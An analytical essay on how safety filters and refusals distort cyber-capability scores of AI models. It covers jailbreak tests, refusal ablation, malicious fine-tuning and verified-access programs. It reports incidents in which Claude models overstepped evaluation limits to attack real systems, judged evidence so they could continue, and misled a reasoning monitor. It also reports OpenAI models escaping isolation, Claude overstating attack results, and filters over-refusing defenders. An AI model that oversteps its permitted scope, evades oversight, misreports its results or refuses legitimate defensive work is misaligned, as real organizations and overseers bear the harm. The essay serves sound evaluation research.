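Anthropic loosened the filter again with Fable 5.2. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that early testing by the company showed about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Cyber blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. The figures cover Anthropic's website, its coding tool Claude Code and its work assistant Cowork. The company considers the safeguards as robust as before.

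If users made similar requests of both models and the new filter still stops everything dangerous, about 60% of Fable 5.1's cyber blocks were over-refusals of requests that Anthropic now considers acceptable. If the new filter misses some dangerous requests, the share was lower. Block counts can't distinguish these cases because they don't show which requests the filter stopped.

The fall in blocks also doesn't predict Fable 5.2's hacking score. A benchmark that asks for exploits could still set off the filter on every task, even if defenders meet far fewer blocks in their daily work. According to Pogorelec, Fable 5.2 still blocks penetration testing and exploit generation, and Opus 4.8 still answers the cyber requests that Fable 5.2 blocks.

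Anthropic's main published cyber comparison for the new pair doesn't measure the effect of the safeguards either, because both models ran without a filter. On a test with 1,829 known vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6%, and Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%. The 8.3-point gap therefore reflects skill. Estimating how much performance a Fable 5.2 user loses to the safeguards would require the score of Fable 5.2 itself or, failing that, of Opus 4.8.

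Some customers can also benefit from the restricted model's skill at finding flaws without direct access to it. Claude Security, which scans code for vulnerabilities, runs on Mythos 5.2 and is open to Anthropic's enterprise customers even if they have not joined the Cyber Verification Program. Neither a Fable score nor a direct test of Mythos measures what these customers get.

### Which configurations outsiders tested

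In its tests of the June pair, Britain's AI Security Institute measured hacking skill using early checkpoints of Mythos 5, which are versions saved before the final one. It also attacked the final launch version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards to see whether they would hold.

In the skill tests, Mythos 5 performed about as well as the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. Mythos 5 completed a simulated attack on a company network, called "The Last Ones", in six of ten attempts. It reached step 21 of 23 on a similar network with basic defences, and no model had gone past that step. It didn't complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system, which Mythos Preview had done in three of ten attempts. The institute warned that these networks are small and no defenders respond to the attack.

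The institute doesn't specify in its statement how much refusal training the checkpoints had received. Anthropic says it may give outside evaluators versions with harmlessness training, versions without it, or both. Readers therefore can't tell whether the model's own refusals lowered any of these scores.

The tests with safeguards on used different tasks from the tests with them off, so subtracting one set of results from the other wouldn't show how much the filter reduces measured hacking ability. Within a few hours, the institute's testers had a jailbreak that got the model to answer single questions about offensive hacking. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of a malicious agentic task, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete a long one. The work was still under way when Anthropic released the model, and the institute cautioned against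 using the time the jailbreaks took as a measure of how robust the safeguards are.

Several other outside tests of Fable's safeguards didn't use Fable's weights at all.

| Test | What the testers attacked | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's public contest, June | Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | Two successes on simpler tasks in about 100,000 attempts |
| Gray Swan's private contest, June | Fable 5 | No success in 2,000 submissions |
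| Trajectory Labs, June | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | An exploit for one Firefox flaw, and successes on several simpler tasks |
| Trajectory Labs, September | Fable 5.1 | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone in about 74 hours |

A test on Opus 4.8 can show whether a filter notices an attack, but not what an attacker who got past the filter would obtain from a more capable model. The filter also differs slightly between models, because Anthropic has to train the probe separately for each model's activations. In the September test, Trajectory Labs obtained an exploit in four sessions, and in each one a second, less capable model supplied crucial parts. Anthropic expects that less capable models could achieve similar results unaided. A score for Fable 5.1 alone would still leave out what people can do with two models together.

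OpenAI's published cyber results for Astra come from the trusted-access version, so they correspond to Mythos's scores, not Fable's. Evidence about the ordinary version comes from outside tests such as CyberDualEval and Vals AI's CyberBench. Subtracting Astra's CyberBench score from OpenAI's results would mix the effect of the safeguards with differences between the benchmarks.

Vals AI's two entries for Claude Opus 5.5 are closer to a controlled comparison, because both test the same model on the same benchmark. The higher-scoring entry is labeled "CVP", the initials of Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. If that is what the label means, verified access raised the score by about 19 points. Unlike the figures for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, this gap comes from running both configurations.

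## Scores from models with refusal training removed

A model can still refuse requests after its developer switches off the filters around it. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses some highly dual-use requests in this setup, such as penetration tests of live systems. A helpful-only variant lacks the training that produces those refusals, but its score may differ from the ordinary model's partly because the variant gained or lost skill.

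### What a safeguards-off score leaves unmeasured

In its June 2026 tests, Anthropic used its helpful-only variant for some biology tests but not for hacking, so any hacking task that Mythos 5 declined would have looked like a failure.

Refusals probably lowered Mythos 5's scores on those benchmarks only slightly. It wrote a working exploit in 88.4% of the Firefox attempts, so refusals can't have lowered that score by more than 11.6 percentage points. None of the 500 cyber transcripts that Anthropic sampled showed enough sign of refusal to need a researcher's review.

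A score measured with safeguards off misses more of a model's ability when the model itself refuses the work, and figures from OpenAI suggest how much. Help Net Security's *GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses security researchers’ requests far less often* (2026) describes an internal benchmark of requests that involve chaining exploits, bypassing logins, or gaining more rights on a system than an account should have. The Next Web reports that Sol completed 1.5% of them in its standard version and 2.0% with the filters off. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI built from Sol and trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

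Switching off the filters added half a percentage point, and the extra training added 93 percentage points. Sol would score near zero on a safeguards-off test made of such requests, however skilled it was. OpenAI designed the benchmark to track how often a model agrees to a request, so the 95.0% score is closer to a compliance rate than to a measure of skill.

Yet Sol readily attempts other offensive tasks in the same configuration. On ExploitBench, the test of exploits for Chrome's JavaScript engine, Sol with the filters off beat GPT-5.6-Cyber and used fewer tokens when each run had 300 turns, though the gap narrowed at 600 turns. Sol could not have won while refusing 98% of the tasks. Even with safeguards off, refusals can therefore hide almost all of a model's ability on one benchmark and very little of it on another.

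### How testers obtain a model that does not refuse

A developer can train a variant from a partly trained copy of the model, leaving out the examples that teach it to avoid harm. Outsiders can't do this, because it requires the unfinished model and the training data. The variant also lacks anything else the ordinary model learned in the skipped steps.

Anyone who has the weights can train the model further. Some of this training only rewards the model for complying, while some also aims to raise its skill by using tasks from the field under test, such as CTFs. The resulting score estimates what the model could do after a capable attacker had modified it, which may be more than it could do on release.

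Outsiders can also edit an open-weight model's weights directly to weaken the internal patterns that accompany refusals. Researchers call the result a refusal-ablated, or "abliterated", copy. The editing isn't meant to teach the model anything, although it can damage the model.

### Planting a flaw in safe code

A small experiment gives the simplest demonstration that a model's willingness and skill are separate. In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) asked three sizes of the open-weight coding model Qwen2.5-Coder to rewrite safe Python programs so that they contained a known type of database flaw. They wanted to know whether such programs could help train software that detects flaws. They then repeated the requests with refusal-ablated copies of the models.

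| Model size | Refusals by the ordinary model | Flaw planted by the ablated copy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | Almost none | 25–48% |
| 7 billion parameters | 5% or 73%, depending on the set of programs | 89–90% |
| 14 billion parameters | 100% | 88–97% |

The largest model would have scored zero and come last if it had been tested only in its ordinary form. Its ablated copy did about as well as the 7-billion-parameter copy and far better than the smallest. The smallest model had hardly refused before ablation, and ablation did not make it good at the task. Carleo and colleagues conclude that removing refusals reveals ability a model already has but doesn't add any.

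A low score from an edited copy could also mean that the editing had broken the model, so the researchers rejected copies that had become noticeably worse at predicting harmless text or no longer wrote sensible code. Over 93% of the programs from the accepted copies were valid Python.

The task was easy, though, because the prompt named the flaw and included instructions for introducing it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether a model could find or exploit a flaw on its own.

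### Finding and fixing flaws with refusals removed

In July, *Beyond Refusal* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of security work. It compared two open-weight models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.6 27B, with refusal-ablated copies that others had published. Both versions of each model ran with the same prompts and settings, and with no provider filter.

All the tasks were defensive. The models had to decide whether a piece of code was vulnerable, name the type of flaw and point to the faulty lines. The Gemma pair also had to locate the cause of flaws and write patches. The researchers worded requests in three ways: as an ordinary code review, as an internal security review with permission to inspect the code, and as a review in professional security vocabulary.

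Refusals made almost no difference to Gemma on the simpler tasks, where both versions gave usable answers at least 97% of the time. The table combines the three wordings.

| Correct answers | Gemma, ordinary | Gemma, ablated | Qwen, ordinary | Qwen, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the code is vulnerable | 58.42% | 57.22% | 55.67% | 56.83% |
| Type of flaw | 19.25% | 18.50% | 13.50% | 15.83% |
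| First line named is faulty | 9.00% | 10.10% | 4.10% | 6.95% |

The clearest change is in Qwen's ability to point to a faulty line. Refusals probably didn't cause it, because both the original and ablated versions gave usable answers at least about 98% of the time in a smaller round of the same kind of task. The editing seems to have changed the answers themselves. The ablated version may be better at locating flaws, or just more likely to name a line.

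The gaps of about a point are weak evidence of a change in skill, because both versions' answers depended heavily on wording that should not have mattered. When the researchers changed only the amount of security vocabulary in a request, ordinary Gemma named a different type of flaw in 28% to 33% of cases, and its ablated copy did so in about 29%.

The gap was much larger for patching. Li and colleagues asked each version of Gemma to patch 59 flaws in Java programs, using all three wordings for each flaw, for a total of 177 requests per version.

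| Stage reached | Ordinary Gemma | Ablated copy |
|---|---|---|
| Usable patch | 53 | 120 |
| Patch applies to the program | 44 | 115 |
| Patched program compiles | 16 | 58 |
| Patch stops the known attack | 3 | 12 |
| Patched program passes all tests | 2 | 6 |

Most of the gap between ordinary Gemma and the ablated copy comes from the prompts that mentioned permission or used security vocabulary. Ordinary Gemma wrote 32 usable patches for the neutral requests, 13 when the prompt mentioned permission and 8 when it used security vocabulary. The ablated copy wrote 40 for the neutral requests and 80 for the other two sets together. Statements of permission were also associated with fewer usable answers in the student contest, but here the researchers chose the wording and kept the flaws the same.

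A reply was unusable if the researchers' program could not extract a patch from it, so badly formatted replies failed as well as refusals. Ordinary Gemma failed this step on 27 of the 59 neutral requests, where it had little reason to refuse.

The published counts allow a rough separation of willingness from skill:

ratio of scores = ratio of usable-answer rates × ratio of success rates per usable answer

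The ablated copy's score for patches that compile was 3.6 times ordinary Gemma's. It gave about 2.3 times as many usable patches, and each was about 1.6 times as likely to compile. The second factor may overstate any added skill because of the same selection problem: most of ordinary Gemma's usable patches came from neutral requests, and most of the copy's did not. On neutral requests alone, the copy's usable patches were about 1.4 times as likely to compile.

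Li and colleagues also requested patches for 71 Python flaws and 65 C and C++ flaws, using only neutral wording. Ordinary Gemma did slightly better, writing usable patches for 68 of the Python flaws and 62 of the C and C++ flaws, compared with 61 and 54 for the copy. Across these and the neutral Java requests, ordinary Gemma fully repaired 15 of 195 programs and the copy fully repaired 10.

Ablation therefore removed a large obstacle when a request sounded like security work, and may have made Gemma slightly less reliable on other requests. The researchers caution that the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of safety training, since they tested the copies as published. They also never requested an exploit, so their results don't measure how much ability refusals hide in a hacking test.

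### Training gpt-oss on hacking tasks

OpenAI ran a more direct test before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model, so testing only the released version could understate the danger. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They trained one version to comply with unsafe requests and another to solve CTFs, and they call this approach malicious fine-tuning.

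The CTF training used 264 challenges. It appeared to raise the score slightly on a separate set of professional-level challenges, but the gain was within the margin of error. On five simulated networks, every version scored zero unless it received hints. None of the other methods the researchers tried for drawing out more skill added more than four percentage points.

Wallace and colleagues say compliance training had only a small effect because the original gpt-oss never refused the cyber tests. It failed for other reasons, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches.

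In biology, by contrast, the released model scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused them all. After further training, it scored above the expert baseline of 20%. Part of that gain came from added skill, but the original score gave no indication that such a gain was possible.

The cyber result is also relevant to Meta's suspicion that gpt-oss-120b gave "soft refusals" on Cybench by outlining attacks instead of carrying them out. If the model had failed many tasks for this reason, training it to comply should have recovered some of them, but OpenAI saw no meaningful benefit. However, the two companies used different tasks and tools, and training a model to answer unsafe questions may not stop it from merely outlining attacks.

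For comparison, the researchers used the production version of a stronger OpenAI model, o3, rather than a helpful-only version, because o3 refused only 0.7% of the time. This was reasonable because refusals could have lowered its score by at most 0.7 points. Using the production version of a 2026 model such as Sol would greatly understate its ability.

### Variants that gain or lose skill

Developers now sell some customers models that refuse less, but gaps between these models' scores and those of the standard models are hard to interpret. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* gives results for GPT-5.5 and for GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI built from it for specialized security work. The last column of the table shows the refusal rate for GPT-5.5 that would account for the whole gap if the two models were equally skilled and GPT-5.5-Cyber never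 refused.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5-Cyber | Refusal rate that would explain the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym: trigger a described flaw | 81.8% | 85.6% | 4% |
| SEC-bench Pro: find flaws in browser engines | 63.1% | 69.8% | 10% |
| ExploitGym: write a working exploit | 25.95% | 39.5% | 34% |

The gap is widest for exploits. Either refusals or special training in exploit writing would produce this pattern, and only a count of GPT-5.5's refusals on these tasks could distinguish between the two explanations.

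Such training can also make a model worse at some security tasks. GPT-5.6-Cyber did worse than plain Sol on a test of finding vulnerabilities and writing reports about them, which OpenAI attributes to shorter, less detailed reports. A tester who used GPT-5.6-Cyber to estimate how Sol would do on that test if it never refused would get too low a score.

Estimates of the damage from ablation vary. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that ablated copies of four reasoning models usually scored 5% to 30% lower, in relative terms, on harmless reasoning tests. A 30% drop would lower a benchmark score from 80% to 56%. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) found much smaller effects in 42 edited models, whose average capability scores changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 percentage points.

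Helpful-only variants from the developer can also understate a model's ability. The Mythos 5 variant still showed some reluctance in its transcripts, and the helpful-only version of Astra had no consistent advantage over ordinary Astra in OpenAI's biology tests. It scored 0.35 to ordinary Astra's 0.40 on predicting protein function, but 0.45 to 0.42 on predicting how well viruses enter cells, and it did slightly better on predicting viral evolution.

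For the protein test, OpenAI put the higher of the two scores in its table. This makes sense for a safety decision, because a success by either version shows that someone could get that performance from the model family. But when the scores differ this little, the higher one will sometimes be higher only by chance.

### Which versions developers scored for hacking

Direct comparisons between a helpful-only model and its ordinary version seem rarer for hacking than for biology. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and its later card for Astra both include biology results from helpful-only versions, but neither mentions one in its section on cyber capability. Anthropic's June card doesn't include a comparison for hacking either, so the gpt-oss study remains the clearest example, and the model it covers didn't refuse.

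| Developer and model | Version behind the hacking scores | Version trained not to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, gpt-oss-120b | Near-final version of the released model | Also scored, as was a version trained on CTFs |
| OpenAI, o3 (in the gpt-oss study) | Production version | Not used, because o3 rarely refused |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 | Not stated | None named |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Version available to vetted users | None named |
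| Anthropic, Mythos 5 | Safety-trained weights with filters off | Used for biology only |
| Meta, Code World Model | Model without extra training to comply | Planned for future reports |

Reports from outside testers can also leave it unclear whether refusals lowered a model's score. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges against real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but doesn't specify whether filters were on or how often either model refused. On a separate set of tasks about evading detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Both may lack the skill to complete the remaining tasks, or both may refuse some of them.

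Filtering a model's training data can also lower its score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that Beam's developer kept collections of exploits, malware code and practical attack methods out of the training data, and also trained the model to refuse. The report uses 50 of Irregular's challenges and rates Beam's offensive ability as "competent but clearly bounded". Removing Beam's refusals would reveal only the skill that remained after this filtering. Someone with the weights might be able to restore some of the missing knowledge through further training, and a tester would have to do the same to find out how much.

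Meta did not include malicious fine-tuning in its tests of Code World Model, though it noted that a fuller assessment would require such training. The omission matters more than it would for a model with private weights, because anyone who downloads Code World Model can do the fine-tuning themselves.

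## Evidence from real incidents and from defenders at work

Attackers who use a model through its maker's service have to persuade it to help, unlike those who can retrain it. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a Chinese state-sponsored group got Claude to help attack about 30 organizations by convincing it that the work was legitimate security testing.

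A benchmark that asks openly for an attack and counts refusals as failures would have underestimated what this group could get from Claude. But the campaign is a poor measure of Claude's skill. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins, and Claude often overstated its results, sometimes reporting logins that did not work. The group's sustained activity also gave it away, and Anthropic banned its accounts. A benchmark of separate tasks doesn't capture that limit. Anthropic has since strengthened its filters, so the case is weak evidence of what the same claim would achieve now.

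### Hacking tests that reached real systems

A misleading description of the setting also contributed to four incidents during Anthropic's hacking tests. Anthropic described three of them in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and added the fourth in a longer assessment in September.

In each incident, a Claude model was working on a CTF from an outside testing company. The prompt described a simulation without internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. But a configuration error had left the internet connection open, and the models broke into real organizations' systems. This happened in seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work.

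The models ran in the safeguards-off configuration, so once a run had left the exercise, stopping it was largely up to the model.

| Model | How it described the real systems | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | A real company that was part of the exercise | Continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | A simulated internet, after briefly suspecting a real one | Continued |
| Internal research model | A replica of the internet, and much later a real company | Stopped when it recognized the company |
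| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Machines that belonged to the exercise | Tried to quit when it lost its target, then continued |

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models. The models had apparently mistaken the real systems for part of the test. Anthropic revised that view in September, after finding that the models tended to interpret evidence in ways that let them continue.

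The clearest sign of this comes from Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model one result from the run at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the results to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labeled the evidence as real in only about 1% of its steps. Part of the gap arises because the copies had to say whether each result was real, whereas the model in the run could ignore the question and did so in 27% of its steps. But it described the results as simulated in the remaining 72%.

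### Signs of reality and signs of permission

Anthropic replayed parts of the runs with small changes to learn what would have stopped the models. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 went on to engage the real company's site. The percentages are consistent with 48 replays per version.

| What Anthropic added | Only read pages or data | Went further | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 47.9% | 20.8% | 69% |
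| A record showing an established business | 50.0% | 16.7% | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 20.8% | 2.1% | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Evidence that Opus 4.7 lacked permission made a large difference, but more evidence that the company was real made almost none, since Opus 4.7 had already concluded that it was. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that the prompt seemed to matter more than whether the model recognized a live site.

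Without such reminders, Opus 4.7 questioned who owned the site or whether it had authorization in only 1.5% of replays. When asked directly whether it was authorized, it claimed to be in 75% of answers, but when Anthropic then asked who had granted the authorization, the model always admitted that its actions were not permitted. The testers had authorized an attack on a fictional company, and the model had applied that permission to a real company with nearly the same name.

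Mythos 5 was harder to stop with evidence. When it was about to commit to its plan, signs of a real system raised how often it said the target might be real from about 11% of replays to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the test environment stayed at about 45%. After an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet, it dropped the original plan in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

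Explicit instructions also worked on Mythos 5, but their effect faded quickly. The model stopped in 90% of replays when the last thing it had read was a reminder to stay within the named targets. It stopped in 55% when one turn of its own work followed the reminder, and in 40% when three turns did. An instruction given at the start of a many-hour run may fade in the same way, although Anthropic tested gaps of only up to three turns.

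The internal research model shows why one run isn't enough to judge a model. In July, Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that this model, the newest of the three it had examined, stopped once it recognized a real company. But in later replays from the same point, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped after more than ten actions, but the original decision looks at least partly lucky.

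### How a test framing affects more than compliance

Testers describe a task as an exercise so that the model will attempt it. In these runs, the description also influenced how the model interpreted what it found later, which systems it counted as targets, and whether it expected to harm anyone. For example, when outside security scanners ran software that Mythos 5 had published, the model took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

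Anthropic then built simulated CTFs whose only solution lay outside the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. In every run with such an action, the model had expressed a belief that at least part of the setting was fake. This suggests that models are more willing to take harmful actions when they think they are in a test. The percentages don't show how often a model would harm a real system by mistake, because the setting was in fact simulated and an automated auditor was trying to provoke misconduct.

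A hacking score obtained under a test framing therefore measures how a model performs when it may be treating the harm as imaginary. An attacker who deceives the model in a similar way might get similar performance, but the score is a poorer guide to how the model would perform on a target it treats as real and off limits.

A model can also score zero because its intended target has become unreachable, as happened before two of the incidents began. If the model stops at that point, it fails the automatic check even though it neither refused the task nor lacked the skill for it. It might score higher by continuing and finding the flag somewhere it had no right to look, even though that is worse conduct.

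Some of the persistence came from models having no way to end the task. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to quit eight times, but a configuration error prevented it. In replays, Anthropic gave the internal research model a way to end the task without penalty, and the model always used it within four turns of losing its target.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) responds with new rules for outside testers, who should confirm that each task is solvable and set limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as statements about the environment. If the connection turns out to be open, the instruction still applies, but a statement that there is no internet access would be false and give the model a reason to doubt what it sees.

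Better wording may not be enough. The same post mentions a separate incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, where testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 access to the live internet and it still took unauthorized actions there.

A framing that makes a model more willing to hack can also trigger a cyber filter. When Anthropic ran the cyber filters of three of its models, Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, on the transcripts of the three July incidents, all the filters triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an offensive CTF. With production filters on, these tests would have ended before the models reached a real system.

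Framing can also mislead a monitor that reads the model's reasoning. Anthropic's offline monitor, a language model that looks for sabotage and recklessness, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5's talk of a simulation had led the monitor to conclude that the actions were permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, leaving only the messages, actions and results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

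### Defenders whose requests were blocked

Defenders face the reverse problem because their work is legitimate but its content resembles an attack. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, detected an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI later traced the attack to its own models, which had bypassed the controls meant to isolate them during internal cybersecurity evaluations.

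Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that its staff tried to investigate the incident with frontier models from commercial providers, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests. The staff had to include large amounts of the attacker's commands and code in those requests. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines. The staff then analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the attacker's data and the stolen credentials inside the company.

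Hugging Face didn't name the blocked models. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Claude Opus and Fable, while Fortune (2026) mentions only an unnamed model from a leading American company.

If Fable 5 was among them, benchmark results would have been a poor guide to its behavior in this emergency. It did well on Kassianik and colleagues' defensive investigations, so its filter evidently allows some work of this kind. Logs full of live attack commands may be more likely to trigger the filter. The case fits the broader pattern in CyberDualEval, where Saebo and colleagues found that the five models that refused every risky request also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones. But CyberDualEval has no log-analysis tasks, so its percentages can't be used to predict how often an investigator would be blocked.

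In *The safety penalty*, written for Cisco's security research group, Talos, Bianco (2026) uses the case to argue that safeguards put defenders at a disadvantage. He points out that each refusal sends an analyst back to manual work during an attack, when time matters most. Attackers avoid this problem, he argues, because they can choose a model that doesn't refuse. This is largely true of attackers who are content with open-weight models. Those who want a particular hosted model still face obstacles. The espionage group had to deceive Claude and later lost its accounts.

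Bianco also argues that hosted models once reasoned well enough to justify putting up with their refusals, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap. Benchmarks run with filters on can't settle this, because refusals lower the hosted models' scores.

According to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), refusals are pushing security vendors to build products on several models and to host open-weight models themselves. A test of such a product would measure the combined ability of its models, including whichever one takes over after a refusal.

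CrowdStrike's *When AI Guardrails Expose Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes how blocked requests can alert defenders to a security problem. This works only if filters block requests about flawed code more often than requests about sound code. To the extent that they do, a benchmark that scores a block as zero discards a sign that the model or its filter had detected a flaw.

### Authorization attached to the account

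Providers have tried to reduce such blocks by verifying customers. Antipov (2026) describes two of these verification programs, Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, in *Хочешь проверить эксплойт — сначала докажи ИИ, что не злодей*, an article for the Russian security site SecurityLab. Both programs give approved specialists fewer automatic refusals but still ban plainly malicious work.

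OpenAI's program covers tasks such as finding vulnerabilities, analyzing malware and checking patches. Customers need a higher level of access for riskier work, including controlled exploit development. Their access depends on their verified identity, organization, type of work and account security.

With verified access, the provider checks the customer in advance and links permission to the account instead of relying on a claim in the prompt. Two testers can therefore send identical tasks to the same model and get different scores if only one has a verified account.

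Suppose a model solves 80% of the tasks it attempts. If the service lets through 10% of the tasks from an ordinary account and 60% from a verified one, the model scores 8% and 48%. In practice, the success rate would probably change too, since the extra tasks may be harder. The gap between Vals AI's two entries for Claude Opus 5.5 presumably has a similar cause.

Outside testers may have another level of access, since Anthropic gives cyber evaluators and some early partners models with reduced safeguards. Compliance rates can therefore differ between accounts using the same named model, so a published score needs to include the access level of the account used.

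The demands of verification keep some legitimate users at the ordinary level of access. In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a product engineer describes asking Claude Code to look for easy security improvements in his own product. It found a flaw with a one-line fix, and then the safeguards stopped the work. He objects that applicants to the Cyber Verification Program must submit an identity document, wait several business days and give up exemptions from data retention, with no guarantee of approval. His post is one angry account, but these conditions could well deter people who handle confidential code.

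Approval doesn't make the answers predictable either. According to Antipov, people in the industry say that even after verification, the same request can get a detailed answer one day and a shortened, safer version or a complete refusal on another. This may be because models vary from one run to the next, because providers adjust their filters, or because a model can refuse by itself after the provider has relaxed the filter, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's tests.

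Because of this variation, benchmark results may not reproduce from one day to another, even from the same account. A shortened answer is especially hard to score because it may leave out the part that the automatic check requires without openly refusing.

The researchers Antipov describes have had different experiences. An employee of a smartphone-component maker who is outside the verified programs said the model stops as soon as it recognizes a security task. Other researchers don't consider the filters a serious obstacle, because they use AI only for preparatory work, such as explaining unfamiliar code, and find the flaws themselves. Paolo Stagno of Crowdfense said his colleagues use hosted models mainly for reverse engineering and search for flaws on local systems to keep the material in-house. Refusals are therefore not the only reason for moving to local models.

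### Why incident reports don't yield a refusal rate

A refusal rate is the number of refused requests divided by all requests of the same kind. Public reports rarely give the total, and the refusals they include are a biased sample, because a report of misuse begins with requests that the model accepted. Attackers who gave up after a refusal cause no incident to report, and undetected attackers are missing too. Anthropic could see only the espionage group's use of Claude, so it couldn't tell what the group had tried with other companies' models.

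Complaints from defenders have the opposite bias. An engineer whose request goes through has little reason to write about it, so the published accounts would look much the same whether filters blocked one legitimate request in five or one in five thousand.

In its July post reviewing its hacking tests, Anthropic reported that Claude reached real organizations' systems in six of the 141,006 runs in which it could have obtained internet access, or about one in 23,500. But many of the 141,006 runs may have ended before the model had any reason to look outside the exercise. In tasks that Anthropic designed to have no permitted solution, Mythos 5 caused severe simulated harm in 82% of runs. Neither figure estimates how often a model would leave the exercise in an ordinary test with an open connection.

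The number of known incidents also depends on how the transcripts were searched. Anthropic's first review missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found no other case of similar or greater severity, but Claude closely examined only the transcripts that automated filters selected. Anthropic has arranged for METR, an independent evaluation organization, to investigate the incidents as well.

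The organizations that publish these accounts also have a stake in how readers interpret them. Anthropic is investigating its own models, and Hugging Face hosts the kind of open-weight models it turned to. Hugging Face nevertheless says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models.

Better numbers could come from defenders' own records. Bianco advises security teams to monitor how often their models refuse, so they can plan for refusals. A team that logged every request, including those the model didn't refuse, would know the refusal rate for its own work. It would also need to record the model version, the date and the account's access level, since a change in any of them could alter the rate.

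## Which version's score should inform which risk judgment

A security team can learn how often a model refuses its work by logging its own requests. Someone deciding whether to release the model has to consider a much wider range of people, from ordinary customers to people who steal the weights, and no single configuration represents them all. Some argue that risk judgments should start from the least restricted version, and others that the version the public gets matters most. Still others propose measuring unrestricted skill and then testing the safeguards separately.

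### The case for the least restricted version

Safeguards hide a skill without removing it from the weights, and some people will be able to use that skill without the safeguards. A developer's staff and vetted customers may work with the filters off. Anyone who steals the weights gets them without the filters, and so does everyone else if the developer publishes them. Other users may find a way around the filters, and the developer may later loosen them, as Anthropic has done twice since launching Fable 5.

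A developer also can't base its decision about how strong a model's safeguards should be on a score that those safeguards have already lowered. With its fallback on, Fable 5 would have looked about as dangerous as Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic might then have concluded that Opus 4.8's lighter safeguards were enough, which would have made available the hacking ability that the heavier safeguards had hidden. With Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic assessed the model's ability first. It found the model much less capable at hacking than Mythos 5, and so gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and 4.8.

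Anthropic briefly defends its choice of version in the June system card and repeats the defence in September. It calls the skill of the model without safeguards "most relevant to our risk assessment" and adds that the scores reflect what customers with access to Mythos for security work can use. The second reason would hold even if Fable's filters were perfect, because the filters don't apply to those customers.

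The model can still refuse requests with safeguards off, so this configuration is not the least restricted version. Its score is the right one for judging what a vetted customer gets. Someone who steals the weights can retrain them, so the score is too low for judging that risk wherever the model refuses. A helpful-only variant would usually give a closer estimate, despite its flaws.

Critics object that this approach overstates what the public can do. An ordinary customer who asks Fable 5 for a browser exploit does not succeed at Mythos 5's rate. A government that uses that rate to predict public misuse may keep a useful model from many people to prevent attacks that the filters would have stopped.

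*LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, by Lukošiūtė and Swanda of Cisco (2025), points out that a benchmark tests one set of tools and instructions, and that attackers may build a better one. The usual defense of the score, that it is a ceiling and not a forecast, is therefore only partly true. The same score can be far too high as an estimate of what a typical customer could do and too low for an expert attacker.

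### The case for the version the public gets

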